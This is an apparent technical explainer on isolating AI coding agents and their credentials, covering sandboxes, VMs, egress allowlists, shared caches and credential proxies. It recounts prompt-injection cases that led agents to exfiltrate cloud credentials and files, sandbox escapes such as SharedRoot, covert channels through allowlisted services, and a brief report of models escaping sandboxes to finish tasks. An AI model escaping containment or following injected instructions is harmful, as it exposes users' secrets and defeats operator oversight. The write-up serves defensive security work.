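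Isolation boundaries have bugs too. In April 2026, Anthropic restored a missing part of its Linux sandbox that blocks connections to local sockets. Later that month, it fixed a setting that had let commands run outside the sandbox without asking the user. Repairing a boundary usually protects everything behind it, including secrets that nobody has listed, while a new filter rule protects only what it describes.

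Removing a credential is better still when the job doesn't need it. Nx no longer has an npm token to steal. For Claude Code's cloud sessions, Anthropic tells users not to put API keys in environment variables, because any command can read them and the service has no separate store for secrets. But removing a credential doesn't always remove the access it gave. An attacker who could start an altered version of Nx's publishing workflow might still release a package, which is why the new approval rule matters too.

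In its reply to Guan, GitHub treated Copilot's problem as part of the runtime's design, and it has not said that it fixed the problem with another filter. Its newer design for agents on its automation service keeps the model key in a separate proxy. Microsoft recommends that design to maintainers, along with a rule against giving one agent all three of untrusted input, access to secrets and a way to communicate with the outside. For the bug-sorting job, that means keeping the model key where neither the shell nor the file reader can reach it.

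## What changes when the agent runs in a separate process, container or machine?

A boundary can stop thefts that scrubbing and the model's own caution both miss. *How we contain Claude across products* (Anthropic, May 2026) describes a test of the company's defences that February, in which a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt contained ordinary setup steps and an instruction to send the user's saved Amazon cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. The request came from the user, so the model had no obvious reason to refuse it. Filtering environment variables wouldn't have helped, because the credentials were in a file. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network connections could reliably stop this kind of theft.

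Anthropic has also seen its models escape a sandbox with no attacker involved, just to finish a task.

### From a restricted process to a separate machine

Sandboxes differ mainly in how much they share with the host, the computer they run on. The most important shared part is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles files, memory and network connections for every program. Programs access these through system calls, and a flaw in how the kernel handles a call can let a program do something its permissions forbid. The table lists the kinds of sandbox from weakest to strongest.

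| Sandbox | What the agent still shares with the host | What would have to break |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | The kernel, and any files the rules let it read | The sandbox's rules or the host kernel |
| Container | The kernel, and any folders the operator connects | The container's configuration or the host kernel |
| Container with gVisor | The kernel, but only through gVisor, and any connected folders | gVisor, then the host kernel |
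| Small virtual machine | The processor, the hypervisor, the host's network code and any connected folders | The hypervisor, the host's network code or the limits on connected folders |
| Separate physical machine | Only a network | A service on another machine, or a login that the other machine accepts |

An operating-system sandbox uses restrictions that the user's system already provides. Claude Code uses Bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. By default, its sandboxed commands can read files across the computer but write only in the project folder, and they have no network access until the user allows a destination. Anthropic added the sandbox partly because users were approving about 93% of permission requests and paying less attention to each one. The sandbox cut permission requests by 84%.

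A container gives a program its own view of the files, processes and network, but all containers on a machine share one kernel. In 2026, a kernel flaw called Copy Fail let an ordinary program alter the copies of files that Linux keeps in memory. E2B, which sells virtual-machine sandboxes, explains that containers on one host share those copies, so a change made in one customer's container reached everyone else's. The fix was to patch the kernel, and the security company Theori listed CI runners among the machines to patch first.

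gVisor adds a layer between the container and the kernel. It intercepts the container's system calls and handles most of them itself, in an ordinary process outside the kernel. Hostile code would need to exploit gVisor first, and even then it would have only limited access to the real kernel. The extra layer slows some programs down. Anthropic uses gVisor on its own servers to run code for its chat product, claude.ai, with a temporary file system for each session.

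A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a flaw in that kernel doesn't directly expose the host. Firecracker, a program for running small virtual machines, leaves out most of the hardware that conventional programs of this kind simulate. Its machines therefore use fewer resources, and an attacker has less code to exploit. According to Anthropic's deployment guide, Firecracker can start a virtual machine in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory. The agent's own programs need additional memory, but the overhead is low enough to give every task a new machine.

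An attacker can also escape from a virtual machine. Firecracker relies on KVM, the part of the host's Linux kernel that runs virtual machines. Wilhelm (2021), writing for Google's security research team Project Zero, pointed out that an operator can sandbox a program like Firecracker, but nothing similar can contain KVM. An attacker who can run code in the host kernel controls the whole machine. Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (July 2026) reported a KVM flaw, CVE-2026-53359, that made this possible on AMD and Intel processors.

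The host's network code is exposed as well. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) describes CVE-2026-99999, a flaw that Paulos Yibelo of the security company pwn.ai found during a contest held by Vercel, a cloud company. Vercel runs each customer's code in a Firecracker virtual machine, but the host kernel still processes the virtual machine's network traffic. A malformed packet could make the kernel return about 32 bytes of the host's memory. Yibelo demonstrated the leak on Vercel's live service. On a test system built to match that service, Yibelo also used the flaw to take control of the host.

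Vercel said nobody in the contest had shown they could read a customer's files or secrets. The Linux developers fixed the flaw by adding a check on the packets' checksum data. pwn.ai had found nothing wrong with Vercel's configuration, so operators could only really fix the problem by updating the host kernel. The team used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as its main reasoning engine, while people directed the work and checked the results. In a separate test, Vercel had told the open-weight model Kimi K3 to break out of the same product, and it failed.

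A separate physical machine protects the user's computer from all these flaws, because the two don't share a kernel or a hypervisor. An agent could reach the user's computer only over the network, for example with a password that works on both machines. A cloud sandbox gives the user similar protection, but the provider often runs many customers' sandboxes on one host, separated by a weaker boundary.

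The bug-sorting job already runs on a machine separate from the maintainers' computers. That protects their personal files, but not the three keys, because the keys are on the CI runner with the agent. The maintainers need to either add a second boundary on the runner or move the keys elsewhere.

### Isolating the commands or the whole agent

Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers the agent's shell commands. The harness runs outside the sandbox and controls whether each command is sandboxed, so an injected prompt or a careless approval can cause a command to run outside it. The harness's own tools also run outside the sandbox, which is how the file reader in Microsoft's test reached the model key.

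Anthropic originally ran all of Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, in a virtual machine on the user's computer. Anthropic didn't expect Cowork's users to be able to judge whether a shell command was safe, so it wanted a boundary that never depended on their approval. No process outside the virtual machine could grant the agent an exception. The user's credentials stayed in the host's keychain, and the virtual machine received only a temporary token with limited permissions.

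With the harness inside the virtual machine, the agent couldn't run if the machine failed to start, so it couldn't help the user find out why. Anthropic moved the harness back to the host and kept only code execution in the virtual machine. It says the change had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still limits which files and network destinations the code can reach. That is a fair description of code execution, but anything the harness does directly now depends on the harness's own checks.

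Anthropic moved local MCP servers to the host too, partly because some of them need to reach databases or other programs there. Docker's *Isolation layers* says that Docker runs the whole agent in a small virtual machine, but local MCP servers that users register through its gateway also run on the host. Docker also forwards the user's SSH agent into the virtual machine by default, so programs inside can use the user's login keys. To know what an agent can do, a user has to check these connections as well as the type of sandbox.

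Although the whole agent is inside, Docker keeps the model key on the host, where a credential proxy adds it to the agent's requests.

A strong boundary also makes the agent harder to monitor. Companies that tried Cowork found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't a substitute for live monitoring.

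### How Cowork's virtual machine exposed the Mac

On 23 July 2026, the security company Accomplish AI published an attack on Cowork that it called SharedRoot. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports that the researchers connected one folder to a new session on a Mac and sent a short message. The agent could then read and write files all over the Mac without asking for permission, including in places where users keep SSH keys and cloud credentials.

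The attack didn't need a flaw in the hypervisor because Cowork had given the virtual machine write access to the Mac's whole file system. Cowork relied on the virtual machine's kernel to block every account except root, the administrator account, from using that access. A flaw in that kernel, CVE-2026-46331, let the agent become root and reach any file that the Mac's user could.

Two months earlier, Anthropic had written that only the user's chosen workspace and a settings folder were visible inside the virtual machine. This was evidently true only for programs without root access. Docker's sandboxes, by contrast, let the agent act as root inside the virtual machine and rely on the hypervisor to protect the host, so a kernel flaw that grants root gives the agent little it didn't already have.

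The Linux developers fixed the kernel flaw in mid-June. Anthropic closed Accomplish AI's report as "informative" and didn't issue a direct fix, but its next version of Cowork ran in the cloud by default, which takes the agent off the user's computer. People who chose to keep running it locally were still exposed in late July. TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* quotes Accomplish AI's advice to connect only the folders the user has selected, or at least to make the wider connection read-only. Connecting only the selected folders would be the better repair, because it would also limit the damage from future kernel flaws. Anthropic would probably have to make that change, since few office workers could do it themselves.

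Accomplish AI estimated that about 500,000 Mac users had been exposed. SOCRadar's *SharedRoot* (2026) found no confirmed cases of criminals using the attack, and the researchers hadn't established whether it worked on Windows.

Two similar headlines make it easy to confuse SharedRoot with another attack. SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability*, from 27 July, covers SharedRoot. SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026), from 2 July, covers an attack by a different company, Armadin, on the Windows version.

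Armadin's attack started on the user's computer and went into the virtual machine. SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) explains that a Windows service accepted instructions for the virtual machine from any program with Anthropic's signature. Armadin ran its own code inside a signed program. The service then passed on two settings without checking them, which let Armadin run commands as root in the virtual machine and turn off its network filter.

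Anthropic said this wasn't a security issue, because the attacker must already be able to run code on the computer. That is a reasonable answer if the concern is whether an agent can get out, since the attack doesn't show an agent reaching the Windows host. But the service let its client switch off the sandbox's limits, and a company might want those limits to hold even if another program on the computer is hostile. Armadin advised organisations that don't need Cowork to uninstall the desktop app, and suggested that others restrict and monitor the programs that could be used this way.

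### Egress allowlists

Most sandboxed agents need some network access, if only to reach their model. Vercel warns that an agent can escape containment without crossing the virtual machine's boundary if it finds "one network path the security model failed to account for". The usual control is an egress allowlist, which names the destinations the sandbox may contact and blocks everything else.

The operator usually wants to list sites by name, but a network connection goes to a numerical address. Vercel's filter reads the site name that a program sends when it opens an encrypted connection. In a post about the filter, Vercel explained that blocking name lookups doesn't stop a program that already has the address, and that blocking addresses is too imprecise because one address can serve many sites. It added that a web proxy handles only web traffic and that programs have to be set up to use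 it.

The list can also change during a task. Vercel suggests leaving the network open while a job installs its dependencies, then closing it before untrusted code runs. But installing a package can itself run untrusted code, as happened with the malicious Nx packages. Operators also have to set a policy themselves, because Vercel's default in March 2026 was unrestricted internet access.

A filter that relies on the site name stated by a program in the sandbox can be bypassed if that name is false. Anthropic's guide warns about domain fronting, in which a program names a permitted site but reaches a different one through the same provider. A proxy can address this by decrypting the traffic and checking the request inside. The operator has to install the proxy's certificate in the sandbox so that programs will accept the connection.

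A filter can also misread a hostname. VPNCentral's *Claude Code sandbox bypass could expose credentials and source code* describes a bug that Guan disclosed in Claude Code's network filter, which approved any hostname that ended with a permitted domain. A special character could make the operating system ignore that ending, so the computer connected to a different destination from the one the filter had approved.

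Even a filter that identifies every destination correctly can let data out through a permitted one. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's API to reach the model, so its allowlist included that address. An outside researcher found that a malicious file in the workspace could supply hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the workspace and uploaded them to the attacker's Anthropic account, which the filter allowed because the upload went to Anthropic.

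Anthropic now thinks of an allowlist as a "capability grant", because permitting a domain gives the agent every function the domain offers. It fixed the flaw with a proxy that rejects API requests unless they carry the session's own token. The proxy is inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. Code that gained root in the virtual machine, as in SharedRoot, might therefore be able to interfere with the proxy.

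Claude Code's web-fetching tool had a similar weakness, CVE-2026-54316. The tool could contact Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, without asking the user. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, explains that the approval covered every page on the site, including files that an attacker had uploaded. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), an attacker who could inject instructions could get secrets out through Hugging Face's download counts. The agent would request files in a pattern that encoded the secret, and the attacker would read the pattern from the counts. This is a covert channel of the kind Lampson described. INCIBE lists the severity as medium, and Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.163.

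Narrower firewall rules reduce this risk. Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* describes a firewall that can check the page and the type of request as well as the site. An operator could let an agent download from one repository without allowing access to the whole site. The firewall still can't control what a permitted server does after it receives the request.

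A flaw in Vercel Sandbox let a program inside it get data past Vercel's filter to an attacker. The security startup AIR disclosed the flaw on 12 October 2026, according to *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026). The program could send a specially made digital certificate to a permitted server. While checking the certificate, the server would contact a machine under the attacker's control and pass data to it. The filter didn't block this because the sandbox itself never contacted that machine.

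AIR had seen no evidence that anyone had used the flaw, but couldn't rule it out. It said Vercel needed more time because it wasn't yet clear how to fix the problem, and there was no patch when Smalley's article appeared on 13 October. A general fix may be hard because the forbidden connection comes from the permitted server, which may belong to someone else. In the meantime, an operator can shorten the allowlist and keep valuable secrets out of the sandbox.

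Name lookups can leak data too, because a program can put information in the name it looks up. Vercel applies its allowlist to name lookups as well. VPNCentral's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore sandbox bypass allows covert DNS C2 and data exfiltration* describes this problem in Amazon's service for running agents' code, and warns users not to assume that its sandbox mode blocks all outgoing traffic. The article also cites a September 2025 finding by Sonrai Security that code in Amazon's sandboxes could obtain the sandbox's own cloud credentials from an internal settings service. The virtual machine's boundary did not prevent this because the credentials were available inside it.

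### Code that runs before the sandbox

A sandbox can't contain code that runs before the sandbox starts. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of Claude Code running code or processing a project's settings before the user had agreed to trust the project. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded a repository to review a proposed change, and its settings file included a hook. Claude Code ran the hook at startup, before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading or running anything from the project's settings.

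Google's Gemini CLI also had a flaw of this kind, CVE-2026-12537, in which code ran before the sandbox started. In such cases, the harness runs the hostile code on the host, so a stronger sandbox around the agent's commands doesn't help. Starting the whole agent inside the sandbox helps because the harness then reads the project's settings there.

Running the harness inside a sandbox is safer for the bug-sorting job, where nobody is present to answer a question about trust. The maintainers should start the sandbox first, launch the harness inside it and keep the repository and publishing keys outside. They should also be careful with files that leave the sandbox, because the agent could write a settings file that another program later runs on the host.

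## What still crosses the boundary through shared files and caches?

A coding agent has to read a project, and someone has to collect the files it writes. Sandboxes and CI runners also often reuse stored copies of software packages, because downloading them again for each task would be slow. Every useful sandbox therefore shares some files or services with the outside, and a stronger boundary around the agent doesn't change what passes through them.

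Secrets can enter the sandbox through shared folders. An operator gives an agent access to a folder by mounting it, which makes the folder appear inside the sandbox, along with any `.env` file or saved login it contains. Mounting the folder read-only, as GitHub does with the host's files, prevents the agent from changing the files but not from reading them.

An agent can also affect what happens outside its sandbox. If a program there runs a file that the agent wrote, or takes its settings from one, the agent has in effect acted with that program's permissions. Agents can influence one another too. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated with one another.

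### Project files that other programs run

In July 2026, the security company Pillar Security published seven findings about the coding agents Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity (Google's code editor with a built-in agent). *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports that in almost every case the agent only had to write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run, load or treat as safe, and didn't need to break the sandbox itself. The paper sorts the findings into four failure modes.

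| Product | What went wrong | Failure mode | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | The editor ran commands from a settings file that the agent could write | Project settings that are really code | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | The Python extension ran a program that the agent had replaced | Project settings that are really code | Fixed in 3.1.2 |
| Cursor | The Git extension used settings that the agent had put in an unprotected place | Project settings that are really code | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
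| Antigravity | The editor ran a task file that the agent had written | Project settings that are really code | Google lowered the severity |
| Antigravity | The sandbox allowed whatever its rules didn't forbid | Incomplete denylist | Google lowered the severity |
| Codex | A command skipped approval because its name looked harmless | Commands judged by name | Fixed in 0.95.0 |
| Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI | Docker, running outside the sandbox, did what the agent could not | Powerful local service | Fixed in Cursor 3.0.0 only |

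Four of the seven findings involve files that configure other software. Programmers have long kept such files in their projects so that an editor can build, test and check the code automatically. This was reasonable when the people working on a project wrote the files and reviewed each other's changes. But an agent can write one during a task, after reading untrusted text, and the editor may act on it before anyone reviews it.

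One of the Cursor flaws involved hooks. NVD's *CVE-2026-48124 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw, reports that Cursor could run hooks from a Claude Code settings file in the project without separately asking the user. The hooks ran with the user's own permissions when the agent finished its turn. Claude Code's developers had dealt with hostile hooks by not running them until the user agreed to trust the folder. Asking once at the start wouldn't have solved Cursor's problem, because the agent could write the file after the user had agreed.

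The Python flaw came from the way Cursor's Python extension handles virtual environments. A virtual environment is a folder, common in Python projects, that holds the project's packages and a copy of, or link to, the program that runs Python code. The extension looks for these folders and runs the program it finds in each. Because the extension ran outside the sandbox, an agent that replaced the program could get its own code run there too. Pillar Security's *The sandbox let me edit a venv and something else ran it* gives two ways to fix this: the editor can stop searching for environments automatically, or the sandbox can stop the agent from creating or changing the files that make up an environment. The second would interfere with ordinary work, since setting up a virtual environment is often the first step in a Python project.

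Cursor's Git flaw followed an earlier one of the same kind. Git, the program that tracks changes to a project, normally keeps its settings in a folder called `.git`, and some of those settings name programs for Git to run. According to Intruder, which tracks published flaws, an agent could once write to that folder and have its own commands run outside the sandbox. Cursor 2.5 fixed this. But Git also lets a project keep its settings in a folder with another name, and Pillar's researchers used this to bypass rules that protected particular paths. Cursor's Git extension then ran the agent's program.

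Cursor users who installed updates promptly had most of these fixes well before Pillar published. The Hacker News' *Critical Cursor Flaws Could Let Prompt Injection Escape Sandbox and Run Commands* (2026) dates version 3.0 to 2 April. That release also fixed two flaws, found by Cato AI Labs, that let an injected prompt escape the sandbox.

Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid but lowered their severity because it judged the flaws difficult to exploit. An attacker would have to deceive the developer or get the developer to trust a repository containing hidden instructions. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reported in July that Google had not patched either flaw.

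These attacks do need some unwitting help from the developer, as Google says, but developers open unfamiliar repositories all the time, and reading them is one of the jobs people give to coding agents. The public record of Cursor's Python flaw, reproduced in Lutra Security's *Cursor* (2026), lists a severity of 7.7 out of 10, a score that already accounts for user involvement. The Antigravity flaws aren't identical, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Google was lenient with its own product when it decided to leave them unpatched.

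Cohen and colleagues go further, arguing that an agent able to write other systems' future inputs "was never sandboxed in the first place". By that standard, hardly any coding agent is sandboxed, because its main product is code that someone will run. A developer who runs the project's tests outside the sandbox runs whatever the agent put in them, but has at least chosen to run the project's code. Cursor's Python extension ran the agent's file automatically, and vendors can fix that kind of automatic execution.

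### Local services that act for the agent

An agent can also get past its sandbox by sending requests to a program with more privileges. Docker, which many developers use to run containers, relies on a background service that usually has root access and takes requests from other programs through a socket. AkitaOnRails' *AI-Jail* (2026) explains that the service will share any folder on the host with a container on request, so access to the socket amounts to root access on the host. That makes the service a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. Docker's documentation warns that only trusted users should control the service. Because of this risk, the AI-Jail sandboxing tool now turns off access to Docker by default and warns users who turn it back on.

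*One Docker socket to rule them all* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes a problem that Lisichkin reported to the developers of Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI. On the Mac, all three products had sandboxes that stopped the agent from writing outside the workspace. But if the user had turned on network access, the agent could contact Docker Desktop, which runs containers in a virtual machine with access to the user's home folder. The agent could then use a container to read and change files there, including SSH keys and browser data.

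Cursor's developers agreed that the flaw was serious and fixed it. OpenAI agreed that Codex wasn't meant to allow this and paid a reward. But it classed the report as informational and declined to issue a CVE, the public identifier for a security flaw. It said Codex now blocks access to all sockets except those the user specifically allows. The Gemini CLI team said its documentation already described the risk.

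Pillar's summary of the series and Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI* both describe the problem as fixed, but Lisichkin's account supports this only for Cursor. OpenAI's position is defensible if the default works as described. A user who allows access to the Docker socket so that an agent can run tests may not realise that this also gives the agent access to the home folder. A Gemini CLI user has to find the warning in the documentation.

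These three sandboxes were better designed than Antigravity's in that they forbade everything by default and then permitted particular operations. Antigravity's permitted everything by default, so Google had to anticipate each macOS feature that could start a program outside the sandbox, and it missed some. Lisichkin recommends forbidding everything by default as the short-term fix for Antigravity. That would help, but the Docker finding shows its limit, because the rules control which kernel operations the agent's own process can perform, and Docker's service runs outside that process.

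Codex's other flaw was in its list of commands that don't need the user's approval. The list included a Git command that normally just displays a change but can do more when given certain arguments. OpenAI rated the flaw high severity and fixed it. Cursor's developers had already acknowledged the general weakness of such lists. In a statement published by the security company HiddenLayer (2025), they called Cursor's own list "best-effort, not a security boundary" and told users to rely on the sandbox.

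### How a shared cache exposed Cline's release keys

A CI runner normally starts each job on a clean machine, so one job can't leave files behind for the next. To save time, GitHub's automation service provides a cache where jobs can store downloaded packages so that they remain after the machine is gone. Until June 2026, any job running on a repository's main branch could write to the same cache, even if no one had set up caching for that job.

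On 21 December 2025, the maintainers of the coding assistant Cline added an issue-sorting job in which Claude could run shell commands. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger it. The job could only read the repository and write to issues, and Khan (2026) found in *Clinejection* that the model key was the only secret directly exposed. A separate job, which published a test version of Cline every night, held the publishing tokens for npm and two editor-extension marketplaces.

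Willison (2026) describes a job in which Claude read issues and a nightly job that ran on a different machine. Both stored their packages in the cache under the same name. If Claude followed an attacker's instructions in an issue, the attacker could replace the cached packages with altered ones. The nightly job would then load them and run the attacker's code with access to the publishing tokens.

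GitHub's safeguard was that no job could overwrite an existing cache entry. But GitHub deletes old entries when a repository's cache exceeds its size limit, and an attacker could force these deletions. Khan points out that the attack became much easier in November 2025, when GitHub began deleting entries immediately instead of once a day.

Anyone with one of Cline's nightly tokens could also publish production versions, even though the production job didn't use the cache and a maintainer had to approve each of its releases. The two marketplaces tie a token to the publisher rather than to one extension, and on npm Cline used the same package for nightly and production releases.

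Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, tried several more times to reach Cline, and published it on 9 February. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) says the maintainers removed the vulnerable jobs within 30 minutes. They also stopped using the cache in jobs that hold publishing tokens and began replacing those tokens. But they deleted the wrong npm token. The page they used to check showed no active tokens because it didn't list the exposed one.

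On 10 February, an anonymous person told Khan that they had working Cline credentials. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied the next day that it had revoked every old token. On 17 February, someone used the npm token that still worked to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. This version installed OpenClaw, an unrelated, non-malicious open-source agent, but was otherwise identical to the previous release. About eight hours later, Cline published a clean version and revoked the correct token. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) records that Cline's npm releases now rely on a proof of identity from GitHub's automation service, similar to the change the Nx maintainers made.

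It is less certain how the intruder got the token. Khan found that several nightly jobs had failed between 31 January and 3 February in a way that pointed to Khan's own published tool for testing cache attacks. This is good evidence that someone had tampered with the cache. The issue-sorting job is the most obvious way in, but Khan couldn't tell whether the intruder had used it. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* attributes the attack with high confidence to a bug hunter who came across Khan's test repository. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* says nobody has publicly confirmed the exact method.

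The flaw is hard to contain with either method, regardless of what the intruder did. Scrubbing could have protected only the model key, because the issue-sorting job never had the publishing tokens. Process isolation was already in place, since the two jobs ran on separate machines. A maintainer who reviewed each job on its own would have found nothing that let a stranger publish a release.

In March, Khan described a similar cache attack on the web framework Angular. GitHub changed the cache three months later. According to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), jobs that non-collaborators can trigger can now read the main branch's cache but not write to it. Cline's issue-sorting job is one of these, so the change should block this route. Affected jobs still run, but they log a warning instead of saving to the cache.

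The rule depends on who can trigger a job, not whose text it reads, so scheduled jobs keep their write access. If the maintainers in the bug-sorting example had their agent go through the day's reports every night, it could still alter the cache after reading the same strangers' text. The rule also doesn't restrict reading from the cache, so an untrusted job can read any secret that a trusted job accidentally saves there.

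### Prompt caches shared between customers

Model providers also keep caches. When a model processes a prompt, it computes intermediate results for each token (a word or part of a word). If a later prompt begins with the same text, the provider can reuse those results and start answering sooner. Someone who shares the cache can guess how another customer's prompt begins, send that text and time the response. A fast response suggests that the other customer recently sent a prompt that begins the same way. Repeated guesses can extend the match a little at a time.

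This resembles Lampson's covert channel through changes in a machine's speed, except that nobody has to send the information deliberately. A sandbox around the agent can't prevent it, because the cache belongs to the provider and the agent has to send the provider its prompts. Those prompts may include source code and, as Roleke's tests showed, secrets from configuration files.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, used statistical tests to look for shared caches and found that seven providers, including OpenAI, shared a cache among all their users. Fahey (2026) reports in *CacheProbe* that most providers have since switched to a separate cache for each account or organisation.

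Fahey tested three providers, OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks, in November and December 2025. A simulated victim sent a random prompt of 4,096 tokens, and then a simulated attacker sent one that began with the same 3,891 tokens. Fahey compared the response times with those for entirely new prompts and checked whether the provider reported using cached text. When the victim and attacker had separate accounts with the provider, Fahey found no sign that they shared cached text.

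The sharing returned when both went through OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many providers. OpenRouter normally uses its own credentials with each provider, so its customers all look like one organisation. Groq reported using cached text in every test across two OpenRouter accounts, and OpenAI reported it in 4.8% of requests. Fireworks' response times also indicated sharing, as the average wait for the first token fell from 0.428 to 0.386 seconds. Fahey calculated that the probability of so large a timing difference occurring by chance was about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵, far below the study's threshold of 10⁻⁸.

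The sharing disappeared when customers gave OpenRouter their own provider keys. Fahey first contacted OpenRouter on 14 November 2025. The company acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but didn't reply after Fahey granted access.

These results don't show that anyone has stolen a credential from an agent this way. Fahey tested only one model from each provider, with random prompts. The match has to start at the beginning of the prompt, so an attacker looking for a key deep in an agent's session would have to guess everything before it. An application's standing instructions are more exposed because they come first.

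If a company uses one model key in a proxy for all its agents, the provider may treat those agents as a single customer with a single cache. Fahey warns that custom proxies can have the same weakness as OpenRouter. A company that serves several clients could use a separate provider account for each. Fahey would prefer that providers divide their caches by end user, with the gateway passing along an identifier for each user.

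### Disposable workspaces, review and separate caches

A disposable workspace reduces what crosses the boundary in both directions. The agent works in a fresh clone of the repository instead of the developer's own folder, so an uncommitted `.env` file never enters the sandbox. When the task is done, the operator keeps the changes to the project and deletes everything else.

If the operator exports only changes to files that the repository tracks, altered Git settings stay behind in the workspace. So does the virtual environment in most projects, because developers don't usually commit it. Exporting changes this way would have blocked two of the Cursor flaws. A hook or task file can be a legitimate part of the project, though, so someone has to review it before any program outside the sandbox reads it.

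Cohen and colleagues recommend requiring explicit approval whenever an agent creates or changes a file that can start a program on the host. They also want products to record whether each file came from the user, the repository or the agent. A reviewer could then concentrate on a few risky files. Pillar sells software that tracks such files, so it has a commercial interest in this advice, but vendors could build the same record into their own products.

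A sturdier measure on Pillar's list is to run helper programs, such as Cursor's Python extension, under the same restrictions as the agent. The agent could still tamper with the files they read, but it would gain nothing from it. This may be difficult for an existing editor whose extensions are designed to run with full access to the computer. The sandbox should also block the sockets of local services such as Docker unless the task requires them.

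Disposable machines didn't protect Cline, because the cache remained after they were deleted. Jobs with different levels of trust need separate caches, or at least a cache that only the trusted jobs can write to. Khan goes further and advises against using any cache in a job that holds publishing tokens, because the integrity of a release matters more than saving a few minutes.

Khan's advice to Cline applies almost unchanged to the bug-sorting job. The agent should be able to read files and perform only the issue operations it needs, with no shell or file-writing tools. The publishing job should download its packages afresh for every release. If the maintainers also publish test versions, they should use a separate package name and a token that can't publish the real package.

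## If the credential stays outside the sandbox, can the agent still misuse it?

Anthropic recommends a credential proxy for keys an agent needs, such as the model key in the bug-sorting job. The proxy runs outside the sandbox, holds the real key, and adds it to the agent's outgoing requests.

### One request, step by step

Docker's *Architecture* describes how a request passes through the proxy in Docker Sandboxes, a product that runs each agent in a small virtual machine. For example, the agent might be Claude Code requesting an answer from Anthropic's model.

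1. The harness writes the request with a placeholder where the API key belongs, because a placeholder is all it has.
2. The request leaves the virtual machine and reaches the proxy on the host.
3. The proxy checks the destination against the network policy and stops the request if no rule permits it.
4. The proxy looks up the matching key on the host.
5. It replaces the placeholder with the real key and sends the request on to Anthropic.
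6. The answer returns through the proxy, and the key stays on the host.

If the agent prints its environment, the output contains only the placeholder, which no service accepts. The coding tool that f5xc-salesdemos documented also used placeholders, but it replaced them with the real value wherever the model had put them. Docker's proxy, by contrast, restricts where this happens. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, for secrets a user registers by hand, the proxy replaces the placeholder only in requests to chosen sites, and only in chosen headers (the lines at the top of a web request that carry settings and credentials). An agent that pastes the placeholder into the text of a public comment therefore publishes only the placeholder.

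A service can still return the real key in its response, for example by repeating the request's headers in an error message. Docker's proxy masks manually registered secrets in responses, including in three common encoded forms. This is output redaction again, with the same weakness, so it misses a secret that the service splits across separate fields.

A credential proxy combines scrubbing with isolation. Copilot's filter left keys in the harness, and Amazon's sandbox had cloud credentials inside it. With a proxy, neither the harness nor its commands have the key, and the virtual machine isolates both from the process that has it. A file reader like the one Microsoft tested would read only a placeholder in the harness's environment.

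The key is then as safe as the boundary and the place where the host stores it. Docker uses the operating system's protected password store, but on a Linux machine without one, it uses an ordinary file protected only by file permissions. An escape like SharedRoot, which gave the agent access to the user's files, would expose a key stored that way. Docker's proxy can also fetch a key by running a program on the host, such as a password manager's command-line tool. Docker warns users to keep that program, and any code or settings it loads, out of folders that the sandbox can write to, because an agent could otherwise alter the program and run its own code on the host.

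The proxy protects only the keys that someone has given it. In Docker's clone mode, the agent works on a private copy of the repository, but Docker also mounts the original in the sandbox, read-only, including any uncommitted `.env` files. A user who wants to keep those files from the agent has to store them outside the repository.

### Why encryption forces a choice

Most web services use HTTPS, which encrypts the whole request, including its headers, between the program and the service. An ordinary web proxy passes the encrypted traffic along. It can see which site the program wants to reach, but it can't see the placeholder, so it can't swap in the real credential.

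A decrypting proxy, like the one that can check for domain fronting, can get round this. With its certificate installed in the sandbox, it can pose as the service, put the key in the header, encrypt the request again and send it on. Anthropic points out that this works for any web service and needs no custom tool. However, some programs ignore the usual proxy settings, and the standard function for web requests in Node.js does so by default. Docker catches such programs with a second proxy that enforces the network policy but adds no keys. The service presumably rejects their requests because they lack a valid key, which is inconvenient but safe. A decrypting proxy can also read everything the agent sends through it, so the operator has to protect it.

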